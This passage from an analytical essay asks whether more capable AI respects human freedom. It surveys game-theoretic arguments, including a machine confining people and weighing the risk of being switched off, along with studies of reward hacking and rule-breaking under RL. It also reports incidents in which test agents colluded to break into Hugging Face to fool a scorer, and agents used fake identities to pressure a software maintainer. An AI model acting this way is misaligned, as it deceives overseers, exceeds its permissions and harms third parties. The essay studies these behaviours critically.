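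He grants that a machine with some fondness for life on Earth might spare the light, but then that fondness, rather than trade, would be protecting people. His comparison is convincing for a machine that can take the light with almost no effort or risk, but a weaker machine would have to fight for it.

### Legal rights for AIs

Salib and Goldstein, a law professor and a philosopher, want to make peace benefit both AIs and people more than fighting would. They discuss AIs that are at least as capable as people and have goals that people don't share. Under present law such an AI is its owner's property, and the owner has good reason to shut it down or retrain it. The AI can foresee this, so it has a reason to attack, and people have a reason to attack before it does.

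In their model, each side gets 3,000 points if they ignore each other and 1,000 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. This is another prisoner's dilemma, but the parties can't play it repeatedly, because the loser of the first round is dead or powerless. A contract not to attack wouldn't help either, since no court would be left to enforce it against the winner.

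Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in exchange for computing time. Courts can enforce bargains of this size. If each bargain earns each side 3 points, then after 1,667 of them each side has 5,001, more than it could get by attacking.

This calculation values later points as much as earlier ones. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting later points would, in general, simply mean that more bargains were needed, but this isn't always so. If each bargain is worth δ times as much as the one before, an endless series is worth 3/(1 − δ) points, which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. With a lower δ, no number of bargains is enough. This threshold may not be hard to meet, because an agent making one bargain a day could discount the future by about 20% a year and still meet it,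 and Salib and Goldstein imagine many billions of bargains. Distrust is a bigger problem. If the AI thought there was a 1 in 1,000 chance each day that people would shut it down, endless trade would be worth only 3,000 points to it, and attacking would look better.

They acknowledge that even with rights in place, mutual attack remains an equilibrium, because a side that expects an attack does better by attacking too. They hope that a change in the law would signal to each side that the other means to trade.

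They also cite evidence that trade reduces violence. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks were more likely to vote for peace. These findings are encouraging, but they concern groups of people who can seriously harm one another.

The proposal works only while people have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI that wants to discover prime numbers. If it is short of computer chips, it may pay people to maintain its servers, because people don't need chips to live. If it is short of energy, it won't pay them, because people use energy too and do less with it. Salib and Goldstein say the AI would then have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let humans starve.

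An AI built only to be intelligent would probably want chips most of all, so it might have work for people at first. But chips run on electricity, and as the AI acquired more of them, it could run short of energy instead. Salib and Goldstein reply that a very capable AI might solve this by building fusion reactors.

They would not give AIs every right that people have. In particular, they think a right to self-improvement would make people less safe, because a sudden jump in an AI's abilities could make fighting worthwhile. But an AI whose only goal is intelligence would want to trade mainly to become more intelligent, so the bargain would offer it little unless it could break or evade the limit on self-improvement.

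*Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), an episode of the podcast AXRP, discusses why reputation couldn't serve the same purpose as law. Salib and Goldstein argue in their paper that reputation prevents conflict in small communities, where the same people meet repeatedly, but that large economies of strangers need courts. In a reply to the forum post *AI welfare vs. AI rights*, a reader who objects to shifting attention from AIs' welfare to their economic rights suggests that the most powerful AIs may not need much help from us in securing their rights. If so, the offer of rights may be least useful to the AIs that people most need to pacify.

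Salib and Goldstein accept that an arbitrarily powerful AI would have no reason to cooperate, because it could win easily and do everything for itself. Their argument is about moderately powerful AIs, which they plausibly claim covers a very wide range. In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) proposes a social contract between people and AIs, and expects self-interest to keep even a superintelligence loyal to it. But she also argues that people can't indefinitely keep their advantage over systems that are faster and more intelligent than they are. Once they lose it, the contract will last only as long as the AI benefits from what people offer.

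### A ruler who wants productive subjects

A machine too strong to punish might still have a selfish reason not to destroy people. *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) imagines a machine that gives human welfare no weight and wants zinc, which people own. If people can punish theft, and would lose more by ignoring it than by punishing it, the machine buys the zinc. If people can't punish theft but can flee to a rival machine, the machine limits what it takes so that they will stay.

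If they can't flee either, a patient machine still won't take everything, because people who keep nothing produce little. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people produce 100 units when the machine takes nothing, and one unit less for each percentage point of tax. At a 90% tax they produce 10 units and the machine collects 9, while at 50% they produce 50 and it collects 25, the most it can get.

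Thompson's last case is a machine with no long-term stake in humanity. People can refuse to produce more than they need to survive, so the machine has to pay them in advance to get anything beyond that.

Thompson makes a good case that a powerful machine with bad goals wouldn't necessarily wipe people out. But he compares a machine that people can't escape to a rational autocrat, and says that people become worse off as each protection disappears. A dairy farmer keeps his cows healthy for similar reasons. Refusing to work also protects people only if the machine can't force them to, and slaveholders often forced people to produce far more than they needed to live on. And if the machine could use the land better than the people living on it, it would have no reason to keep them there as taxpayers.

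### Actions that can't be undone

Wissner-Gross's argument from irreversibility could justify sparing people even while they are of no use to the machine. A machine that can't predict what it will need later has a reason to avoid destroying things it can't replace. Suppose there is a 1% chance that it will one day need people, and that they would then be worth 1,000 points to it. Keeping them available is worth 10 points on average, so it should spare them if it would lose fewer than 10 points by doing so.

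But, as with B in the cupboard, the machine can keep people available by confining them, and release them if it needs them. If having them available is worth 10 points, and leaving them free uses 5 points' worth of land and electricity while confining them uses 2, the machine gains 5 points by leaving them free and 8 by confining them. The prisoners can't get back the years they lose, but those years don't count towards its score.

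The best reply is that long confinement also destroys things. People who have spent three generations in an enclosure may no longer know how to run a power station or invent anything. If captivity halved what people might one day be worth to the machine, confining them would gain it only 3 points, and it would do better to leave them free. This protects people more than the argument about destruction alone, although the machine could also train a few captives in the skills it expected to need.

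Irreversibility can also count against freedom. People who are free might switch the machine off for good, and nothing would close off more of its options. If there were a 1% chance of this, and the machine valued its survival at 1,000 points, their freedom would add another 10 points to its expected loss. It would then lose 5 points overall by leaving them free, so it would go back to confining them even if captivity halved their value.

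A machine that followed this argument could therefore give up some immediate gain for the sake of people who had no power over it. But it would keep them as a reserve, and their own judgement about how to live would matter to it only if overriding it made the reserve less valuable.

### Minds above the machine

Wissner-Gross's other argument supposes that the machine may not be the most intelligent thing in the universe. He says in his essay for Edge that even a selfish machine can treat humans well to raise the probability that higher intelligences will treat it well. The argument doesn't require the higher intelligences to watch the machine. If they watched it and rewarded or punished it, this would be an ordinary case of fearing someone stronger.

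For example, two copies of the same program might play one round of the prisoner's dilemma in separate rooms. Because they run the same code, they will make the same choice, so each gets 3 points if it cooperates and 1 if it defects. One copy's cooperation is excellent evidence that the other will cooperate, even though it doesn't cause the other to do so.

Similarly, the machine might think that powerful minds tend to reason alike about weaker ones. Its decision to spare people would then be evidence that a mind far above it would spare the machine. It has a reason to leave people free if

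p × d × L > c.

The machine should be willing to leave people free if p × d × L is at least c. Here p is the probability that higher minds exist and could affect the machine, and d is how much more likely they are to treat it well if it treats people well than if it doesn't. L is how much the machine would gain if they treated it well, and c is how much it gives up by leaving people free. If p is 1%, d is 0.2 and L is 10,000 points, the machine should be willing to give up as much as 20 points.

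Philosophers disagree about whether this is a good way to decide. Under evidential decision theory, which grew out of Richard Jeffrey's work, an agent should choose the action that would be the best news about how things will turn out. Douglas Hofstadter similarly argued that people who reason alike should cooperate in games with each other. Causal decision theorists hold that only an action's effects count. David Lewis, one of the best known, thought that a rational player should defect even against a replica of himself. A machine that agreed with Lewis would ignore d, because nothing it does to people changes what a distant mind will do.

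Even a machine that accepted evidential reasoning might find that d was tiny. A higher mind wouldn't be a copy of it, and could have a different goal and different reasons for acting. The machine might also know its own code well enough to predict its choice, and so would learn little from making it. Wissner-Gross says many supporters of animal rights have already seen the point. Some may have, but the best-known arguments for animal rights are based on the animals' suffering or moral standing, and would hold even if nothing in the universe were cleverer than us.

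The argument fits freedom unusually well, because a machine that wants to keep its own options open would want higher minds to leave it free and would not be content with comfortable confinement. So if it hopes they follow the same rule it does, it has a reason to leave people free instead of just keeping them safe. It would do this even when people were useless to it and couldn't retaliate, so it would seem to an observer to pass the test of respect. By its own calculation, though, it would not be giving anything up. If it became convinced that no higher minds existed, it would lose its reason for leaving people free.

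## What trained AI systems show about capability and respect

Researchers can already observe how AI systems treat people's rules, property and decisions, though no system has yet had to assess the threat from minds superior to its own. This evidence is seriously limited because no company has released a model whose only objective was intelligence, which means nobody has observed the machine that the claim describes.

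Large language models absorb human norms from the writing they learn to continue, as Heylighen pointed out. Companies then train them further with rewards. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes two main kinds of reward training. In one, people say which of two answers they prefer, and the company trains the model to give answers like those, mostly to make it helpful, honest and harmless. In the other, a program checks whether the model solved a maths problem or wrote code that passes its tests. This second kind is now the usual way to build reasoning models and agents, which are models that act through software tools.

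Training on tasks with checkable answers is the closest thing to training for capability alone, since a correct solution earns the same reward whether or not the model is considerate. But the model has already been trained on a lot of human writing about what people owe one another, so if it is considerate afterward, that writing may be the reason. If the model instead becomes less considerate, that is stronger evidence against the claim that intelligence leads to respect than considerate behavior would be for it, because the model became more capable and still lost some of the norms it started with.

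### When breaking a rule earns more

*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (Shen, 2026) reports the experiment closest to a direct test. It gave Qwen3.5-4B, a small language model with about four billion parameters, tasks that it could complete within the rules but could score higher on by breaking them. In one task, the model had to get through a set of computing jobs, partly by sending requests to an outside service. The instructions limited the number of requests, but the service would still answer requests over the limit, and the extra answers let the model do more real work.

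Shen trained one copy of the model on the amount of work alone. Another copy earned the same reward but lost a point if it broke a rule at any stage, even if it put things right afterwards:

reward = task score − λ × (1 if the model broke a rule, 0 if it didn't).

The penalty λ was 0 for one copy and 1 for the other. For a perfect planner, keeping the rules becomes the best choice only when

λ > best score with rule-breaking − best score without it.

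If breaking the rules could add 0.3 to the score, a penalty of 0.2 would still leave the rule-breaker 0.1 ahead. The table gives the results for the computing task, with 48 attempts in each case.

| | Before training | Trained on work alone | Trained with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that broke a rule | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| Attempts that profited from breaking one | 12.5% | 70.8% | 0% |
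| Work done under the normal allowance | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
| Work done under a larger allowance | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |

Rewarding the model only for its work made it better at its job and nearly tripled its rule-breaking. All three versions reached the minimum goal in every attempt, so they didn't need to break the rules to finish. They broke them to do more than the minimum. This is close to the test of respect, because following the rules lowered the model's score and nobody punished it for breaking them.

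When the instructions raised the allowance, the copy trained with the penalty lawfully used the extra requests in 93.8% of attempts, so it hadn't simply learned to avoid the outside service. The habit also carried over to different tasks, in which the owner changed the rules for approving a product partway through. There, it finished the job without any violation in 89.1% of attempts, against 53.1% for the copy trained on work alone, and both did all of the work. So training can make a model both more skilled and more respectful of rules, as long as the reward includes both.

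A second kind of task produced reward hacking. The model had to repair some software and then report evidence that it worked. Its reported score rose almost to the maximum while it did less actual repair. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes similar behaviour in four games with built-in loopholes, which models often learned to exploit without being told to.

Shen's original training tasks all rewarded cheating, but most real ones presumably don't. Shen therefore also trained models on mixtures in which only a quarter of the tasks rewarded rule-breaking. After the same amount of training, the model profited from violations in 18.8% of attempts at the computing task, compared with 81.3% when every training task rewarded them. With more training on the same mixture, the rate reached 97.9%, so the honest tasks had only delayed the habit.

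A model that ignores an owner's spending limit overrides her decision about her own property, although these rules about budgets and paperwork are only distantly related to liberty. The larger doubt is about model size. Shen suggests that stronger models may start out safer, and says that nobody has yet tested whether the harm done by work-only training grows or shrinks with size.

### Power-seeking answers at different stages

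*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) found a more hopeful pattern in another model, OLMo-3-7B-Think. The developers of this openly available reasoning model released copies of it from many points in its training. The researchers gave 16 of these copies the same 76 prompts and had another AI model, GPT-4o, judge whether each answer showed signs of instrumental goals.

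The prompts come from InstrumentalEval, a benchmark that Yufei He and colleagues introduced in their 2025 paper *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer*. They cover evading shutdown, hacking, self-copying, hiding unwanted behaviour, deception, and pretending to share people's aims. In one, an AI organising a climate conference learns that influential sceptics plan to attend and is asked how it would handle them, including by steps that people might not notice.

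After learning from example answers, the model gave instrumental answers to 19 of the 76 prompts. The number rose to 29 after training on human preferences and to 35 early in training on checkable tasks, but fell to 9 by the end. If training for capability steadily strengthened the pursuit of power, the last figure should have been among the highest.

Alparslan and colleagues suggest that a program that marks maths and code gives a model little direct reason to gather resources or deceive anyone. This fits Shen's results, in which a model learned to break rules in tasks where doing so earned reward. OLMo's later training may have offered few such opportunities. On this reading, a model's conduct depends more on what earns reward than on how skilled it becomes.

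These numbers are uncertain, however. When a second AI model judged the same answers, the two judges agreed on 88% of them at the end of training but only 55% at the peak, not much better than chance. The researchers also cut each answer off at 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 words. Reasoning models often write at length before reaching a conclusion, so some of the later copies may have been cut off before they described a plan. The abstract and the main text give slightly different significance figures for the overall fall, but all of them pass the usual threshold.

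The same study also tested a larger version of OLMo, with 32 billion parameters. Training also reduced this model's instrumental answers, from 27 to 17, but it gave eight more than the smaller model at both stages. This difference is weak evidence against the expectation that a more capable model would be more considerate.

### Do more capable models score better on safety?

Comparing more models might show whether respect rises with ability. *Safetywashing (2024)*, an analysis of many safety tests across dozens of models, found that scores on many of the tests rose with the models' general ability and the computing power used to train them. The paper treats this as a warning that a test labelled as a safety test can measure ability instead, though a defender of the claim might welcome the result. For example, a test of whether a model recognises a dangerous mixture of household cleaners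 is largely a test of chemistry knowledge.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, looked for this problem in tests of agents. They measured ability with two exams, one on general knowledge and one on difficult science questions. They then compared the results with several kinds of behaviour using rank correlation, which is +1 if two measures rank the models in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite, and 0 if they are unrelated.

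Models that did better in the exams also did better at customer-service tasks, with a correlation of +0.60. But they tended to behave worse in fictional scenarios where a model could blackmail someone or leak information. The correlation between exam results and good behaviour there was −0.44 across 21 models. Extending the comparison to 40 models weakened it to −0.16, with enough uncertainty that the true figure could still be −0.44 or about zero. For refusing harmful requests when a user tries to trick the model into helping, the correlation was +0.08 at first and +0.34 in the larger group.

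Whether more capable models look safer depends on which behaviour one tests and which models one includes. When Wang and colleagues compared two safety tests across seven models, they found a correlation of −0.64, which suggested a strong trade-off. Across 18 models, the correlation was +0.02.

Incompetence can also look like good behaviour. AgentHarm, one of the tests they examined, sets an agent harmful tasks and scores it as safer the less of each task it completes, so failed attempts count in its favour. The safest of the 18 models by this measure was Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that got only 30% on the science exam. If a model scores well because it can't complete the tasks, its score is little evidence of how it would behave if it could.

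Another test, R-Judge, measures how well models judge whether an agent's recorded actions are safe. A program that always answered "unsafe" would have had a higher main score than five of the 21 models tested.

*PropensityBench (2025)* measured whether models would choose dangerous means and found almost no relation to general ability, with a correlation of about 0.10 between a model's quality and its safety. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the most capable models tested and also among the least safe. *HEARSAYBENCH (2026)* tests how well models apply human rights to people's actual lives, and compares models with newer ones from the same company. The capability score rose by 0.71 from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Claude Opus 4.8, while the score for avoiding harm fell slightly. From Gemini 3 Flash to Gemini 3.1 Pro, the capability score rose by 0.61 and the score for avoiding harm by only 0.11.

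Even a strong correlation between capability and respect wouldn't show that one causes the other. Suppose the richest company builds the most capable models and also spends the most on training them to be respectful. Capability and respect will then be positively correlated, even if capability contributes nothing to respect. If a rival company spent all its money on capability, the correlation could be negative.

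Some evidence suggests that developers matter in this way. Wang and colleagues found that models with similar exam results behaved differently depending on who made them. Mistral-Large resorted to blackmail or leaking in 85% of its decisions, while OpenAI's o3-mini did so in 1%. Within single companies, the relation between ability and good behaviour was sometimes positive and sometimes negative, and averaged close to zero. The researchers warn that this doesn't prove the companies' methods caused the differences, since the study included only a few models from each company and the two exams may miss the skills that matter for acting as an agent.

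### More consistent preferences

Greater capability does seem to change one aspect of models' preferences. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between two outcomes at a time, drawn from a list of 500 that ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They repeated each question and presented the outcomes in both orders to allow for unreliable answers.

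They then looked for cycles in the models' preferences, such as preferring tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea, which make a consistent ranking impossible. Larger models had such cycles less often, and for the largest the chance of a cycle was below 1%. Larger models also expressed firmer preferences across a wider range of outcomes, and a simple formula that gives each outcome a numerical value fitted their choices better.

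This bears on Häggström's reply to Müller and Cannon, which applies best to a machine with clear and stable goals. If preferences become more consistent with scale, future systems may resemble that machine more than today's do. But consistent preferences need not be kind, as the example of the coherent Caligula showed. Mazeika and colleagues report cases in which models valued AIs above human beings, even though developers had already trained those models to be helpful assistants.

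Researchers retrained one model so that its preferences matched those of a citizens' assembly, which reduced its political bias even in situations that weren't in its training. A developer can therefore change a model's preferences without first making it more intelligent. This evidence all comes from models answering "A" or "B" to hypothetical questions, and a model might act quite differently when carrying out a real task.

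### Leaving decisions to the user

Most of these tests measure whether a model avoids harm, which is different from respecting autonomy. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) measures respect for autonomy more directly. It tests 25 models on 3,000 messages from imaginary users, written by an AI model to the researchers' instructions. Each of six behaviours is tested with 500 messages: asking about missing information, accepting a user's unusual values, correcting false beliefs, leaving major decisions to the user, helping people learn instead of handing them the answer, and declining to act as a partner or other close companion.

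The part about unusual values comes closest to measuring respect for autonomy. For example, a user who cares more about palindromes than money might ask for help choosing between them. A model scores well if it helps her choose according to her own values, and badly if it steers her towards the money. The average score was 42%. Models from Meta averaged 56% and models from Anthropic 25%, even though Anthropic's models supported users' agency the most overall.

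The order changes when users ask a model to make a major life decision for them. Anthropic's models averaged 60% for leaving the decision to the user, and xAI's averaged 18%. Scores also varied widely within companies. OpenAI's o3 scored 49%, and its GPT-4.1 scored 3.5%.

Some of the results favour the claim. Twelve of the older models scored under 10% for asking clarifying questions, whereas GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude 4.1 Opus scored between 62% and 81%. But Anthropic's models got worse at keeping social boundaries as they became more capable. The Claude 3.5 models scored 89% to 94%, and their Claude 4 successors scored 12% to 24%. Anthropic evidently knew how to produce this behaviour and then, by accident or choice, stopped doing so. Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that neither general improvements in capability nor current safety training reliably increases support for human agency.

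They acknowledge that their list of behaviours is open to dispute. Someone who has thought carefully and still wants an AI companion might reasonably say that a refusal respects someone else's idea of what is good for her. The human graders who checked a sample of the answers also disagreed a great deal, with an agreement score of 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce.

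A model in these conversations also gives up no reward by asking a user what she meant, so a machine as indifferent as Bostrom's sand-counter could score well. Evidence of restraint that requires a sacrifice has to come from agents with a difficult goal and a chance to reach it by making someone else worse off.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep apart from one another. But some of the agents found a way to communicate, and together they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated with the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, and they reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt,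 2026).

An estimated 1,200 agents used the unauthorised message board, and an estimated 700 of those took part in the attack. Many had received tasks that were impossible because of a mistake. They began looking for a way to pass anyway, and seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

This is the closest recorded case to a machine that pursues a high score in a test of ability. The company had no conflict with the agents and no part in their task. Most of the agents acted against it anyway, because it held information that might help them raise their scores.

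According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents' written reasoning shows they recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical. They joined because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating and because they were inclined to help their fellow agents. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack soon took part. Like Dung's professor of ethics, these agents could describe conduct as wrong with little effect on what they did.

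Some of the AI systems also ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of passing, because the results would be useful to the others. So they would accept a loss to help another being, but only one in their own group. Like Wissner-Gross and Freer's two discs, they cooperated without a rule requiring it.

The investigation had limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, and the company could remove confidential information from their report, though they say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. An agent's written reasoning may also not fully explain why it acts. Most of the agents in the test never found the board, so nobody knows how they would have behaved if they had.

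Training on checkable tasks may be to blame, since Shen found that it can teach models to break rules for a higher score, but this is still a guess. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators of such incidents to find out whether they trace back to particular training runs, which suggests that METR considers the question open.

### Unsanctioned actions in British tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident in the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5, which took part in 43 runs, was behind 17 of these actions. The other two came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in 35.

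In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and used fake identities to press the person in charge to approve it. That person refused, and AISI has found no evidence of real harm. This kind of pressure violates respect for autonomy even when it fails, because the agent is trying to get a decision that the person would not make if she knew the truth.

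AISI gives several reasons for caution. It had allowed internet access, switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests, and not told the agents to avoid manipulating people. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could solve the task only by going beyond its limits, although agents also misbehaved in runs without this mistake. AISI also can't be certain when an agent understood that it was dealing with real people rather than characters in an exercise. The great majority of runs went as intended.

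The filters, which are separate programs that block certain requests and answers, were switched off, but the models kept what they had learned in training. AISI writes that it had not previously been clear that models with safety training needed to be told not to manipulate people. In these runs, the models did not act on whatever concern for others their training had produced when it conflicted with a hard task.

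### Ability mixed with willingness

AISI has also tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's successor to Sol, in a simulation. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, an article by the software security company Socket, reports that Astra tried to attack simulated maintainers of open-source software, who look after code that many others use.

The article also describes a more encouraging result from a separate simulation, in which Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour over 54,218 tasks and Sol received 73. Socket accepts that Astra behaved better in those settings, but says this doesn't show it will stay within its limits everywhere.

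Tests of this kind can easily confuse willingness with skill. The share of runs in which a model completes an attack depends on how often it tries and how often it succeeds:

P(completes) = P(tries) × P(succeeds, if it tries).

Suppose two models each attempted an attack in 30% of runs, and the weaker one succeeded in 20% of its attempts and the stronger one in 90%. The weaker model would complete attacks in 6% of runs and the stronger in 27%, even though both were equally willing. A low rate among weak models may also reflect a lack of skill, as AgentHarm's scores did.

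If an AI's willingness to attack people stays the same while its skill rises, people suffer more successful attacks. The claim that intelligence leads to respect for others' freedom holds only if willingness falls as skill rises, and falls fast enough to offset the added skill.

### What the well-behaved models show

Many capable models behave well. The leading models of 2025 were far more likely than older ones to ask users what they wanted. Astra received fewer than half as many flags as Sol. OLMo gave fewer power-seeking answers at the end of its training than at the beginning, and o3-mini almost never used blackmail. These results would be very surprising if great capability made respect impossible.

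Trained AI systems are also evidence against a crude version of the instrumental convergence argument, which holds that every capable agent seizes whatever it can. These systems usually do what someone asked and then stop. Heylighen would expect this of models that learn from human writing and that companies select for usefulness.

But all of these models learned from people, and companies trained most of them to be considerate as well. They show that capability and respect can go together, which hardly anyone in this debate denies. Supporting the claim would take evidence that respect increases with capability when nobody is training for it. OLMo's final results come closest, because its power-seeking answers became rarer during training on checkable tasks, and they deserve more weight than a ranking of finished products. But the model had already been trained on human preferences, and the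 larger version did worse.

The incidents have the same weakness when used as evidence for the other side. An agent that breaks into a company's systems has been through many kinds of training, and its misconduct could come from a flawed reward, an impossible task, other agents' example, or a belief that the situation was an exercise. The record doesn't show that it misbehaved because it was intelligent.

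### An experiment that would isolate capability

To separate these causes, researchers would need to vary capability while holding everything else constant. They could train versions of a model in several sizes on the same text, then train them at length on puzzles whose solutions a program can check. The puzzles should not reward deceiving or overriding another party. Shen's tasks did, so as the model became more skilled, it also learned that breaking rules is rewarded.

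The researchers would also train half of the copies to be considerate, perhaps through a penalty like Shen's in a separate set of tasks. They would then put every copy in new situations where it could do better by overriding someone who could not retaliate. For instance, a model managing a shared workshop might be able to finish its own job sooner by cancelling another person's booking.

Before counting the results, researchers would need to check that each model can cancel the booking when told to. Otherwise, a model that is unable to cancel could be mistaken for one that shows restraint. They would also need to check that the model can predict that the other person would object, since cancelling shows indifference only if it can. As far as possible, nothing in the task should suggest that it is a test.

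Let R be the share of cases in which the model leaves the other person's choice alone. The effect of capability by itself is

R(more capable, no training in consideration) − R(less capable, no training in consideration).

If intelligence brings respect, this difference should be large and positive, and it should keep growing with model size. If it is near zero, intelligence has no effect on respect. If it is negative, more capable models take more advantage of people who can't stop them. Comparing the copies trained to be considerate with those that weren't, at each size, would show how much that training adds and whether it works better or worse on more capable models.

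Shen used one size of model and says there wasn't enough computing power for a matched comparison across sizes. Large AI companies could run one. The harder problem is that every copy learns from text containing human norms, which appear in contracts, novels, recipes and complaints to the council as well as in books on ethics. Researchers could remove the most obviously moral writing and see whether the results change, but if they removed all the text that contains norms, the model wouldn't understand people.

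Researchers could avoid human-written text entirely by training agents from scratch in a simulated world, as Shah and colleagues did with their pendulums. Those agents don't learn human norms, but they also don't know that another agent might object to what they do. No one has yet built an agent that understands objections without having learned about them from people.

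## Writing other beings' freedom into the objective

If intelligence doesn't reliably lead to respect, designers who want a machine to leave people free have to write that into its objective. In his essay for Edge, Wissner-Gross expected that machines that maximise humanity's freedom of action would reproduce Isaac Asimov's fictional Laws of Robotics as "a happy side effect". Other researchers have worked out what such a machine would have to calculate and tried versions of it on simulated agents and, in two studies, on real people.

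### Replacing Asimov's laws

Under Asimov's Three Laws, a robot may not injure a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. It must also obey orders and protect itself, unless this conflicts with a higher law. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, argue that current robots can't follow such laws, because even human lawyers disagree about what counts as harm. They replace each law with a form of empowerment, which measures how much an agent's actions can determine what happens later.

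| Asimov's law | What the robot tries to increase |
|---|---|
| Don't let people come to harm | How much a person's actions can determine what she later senses |
| Obey orders | How much a person's actions can determine what the robot later senses |
| Protect yourself | How much the robot's actions can determine what the robot later senses |

In one simulation, a laser beam blocks a person's way but can't damage the robot. The robot can raise her empowerment by standing in the beam so that she can walk past. Doing this doesn't help until she is near enough to cross, and standing right next to her would lower her empowerment because the robot would be in her way. The robot's behavior follows from the empowerment objective, so it needs no separate rules about lasers or personal space.

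The measure that stands in for obedience rewards a robot for responding reliably to a person. If it copies her movements whenever it can see her, she can learn to steer it with gestures. Salge and Polani point out that this control is limited, because the robot loses control over its own position as the person gains it. In a simulation where a safety device switched the robot off whenever it came too close to a person, the robot's empowerment fell to zero near her. A robot that acted only to preserve its own options would keep away from her, which supports Wissner-Gross's suggestion that the options that count should be humanity's.

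Salge and Polani don't present this as a complete account of ethical behaviour. The robot looks only a few steps ahead, so it could miss the benefit of rules such as environmental laws, which restrict what people can do now to prevent damage later. The result also depends on which human senses the designers include. If the calculation covers only a person's position, the robot will protect her ability to move about but not her ability to read or talk to her friends.

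### Helping without knowing the goal

A helper that increases someone's empowerment doesn't need to know what she wants. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, add this to an ordinary reward:

reward = reward for the task + c × the person's empowerment,

where c sets how much her empowerment counts. They contrast a robot that carries someone down a blocked corridor with one that clears the corridor so she can walk. Their method favours clearing it.

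In a test of the method, heavy blocks surrounded a simulated person in a grid, and only the helper could move them. Another helper tried to guess her goal from her movements. When it chose between two possible goals and one was correct, it always succeeded, and she took 2.6 steps on average. When neither was correct, it succeeded in only 55% of trials. Sometimes it put a block on top of her goal, and she stood waiting beside it, so the helper learned nothing new from her movements. The helper that maximised her empowerment always succeeded, though she took 4.8 steps on average.

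Du and colleagues then asked 20 people to play Lunar Lander, a difficult video game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing site. An AI copilot shared the controls but wasn't given the site's location. People landed successfully 33% of the time with a copilot trained partly to increase their control, and 17% of the time with an ordinary copilot. To save computing time, the researchers estimated empowerment from how widely the craft's final positions varied over 10 random simulated flights. Chance can also make those positions vary, so the method relies on chance affecting the craft about equally everywhere.

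When c was too high, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, because a craft in stable flight has more options than one on the ground, so players couldn't land, which was the goal of the game.

In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) describe a helper that maximises the number or variety of states another agent, the leader, can reach within a set number of steps. They justify this with the power-seeking theorem of Turner and colleagues. If having more states within reach helps with most goals, a helper can assist an agent whose goal it doesn't know by keeping those states open.

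In one test, the leader could reach an apple only while the helper stood on a switch that held a door open. A helper that looked far enough ahead learned to stand there. In another test, the apple was in a dead end, where the leader would have few places to go. A helper that looked only a short way ahead blocked the entrance, which left the leader with more choices but kept it from the apple, its only goal. Helpers that looked further ahead stayed out of the way.

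Franzmeyer and colleagues also tested a game of tag in which three helpers protected the leader from pursuers. For this game, they measured the leader's choice as the uncertainty, in bits, about its next action, which is quick to compute. The pursuers caught the leader less often when the helpers were rewarded for increasing this measure than when they shared the leader's reward. The researchers suggest that this was because the measure gave the helpers feedback at every moment, while the leader's reward changed mainly when a pursuer caught it.

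This works well in tag, because a player with several escape routes is hard to predict. But it has the same flaw as path entropy. The woman who takes the same bus every Sunday would score almost 0, and a helper could raise her score by making her unsure whether to go.

### A coding assistant that stops at decisions

The largest of these experiments, reported in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025), trained language models to help people write software. The paper starts from a common complaint that programmers accept a long block of code from an assistant, then spend their time fixing a wrong assumption in the middle. Ellis and colleagues wanted an assistant that writes the obvious part and stops where the programmer has a decision to make.

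To create training examples, they take a finished program and pick a random point in it. A language model then estimates how likely each following token is, given what comes before. (A token is a word or part of one.) The assistant learns to write the longest stretch for which

p1 × p2 × … × pi > 2^(−η),

where p1 is the probability of the first token, p2 that of the second, and so on. The researchers choose η, and set it to 4 in their study of real users, so the product had to stay above 1/16, or 0.0625. Suppose the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The product is 0.405 after three tokens and about 0.04 after four. The assistant would therefore learn to write three and leave the fourth to the programmer.

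This relates to empowerment because a choice that everyone can predict carries no information about what happens afterwards. The uncertainty about the programmer's next token is an upper limit on how much that token could determine about the rest of the program, and Ellis and colleagues call their estimate of this limit rough. A token may also determine much less than the limit. For example, a variable's name may be hard to predict and still make no difference to what the program does.

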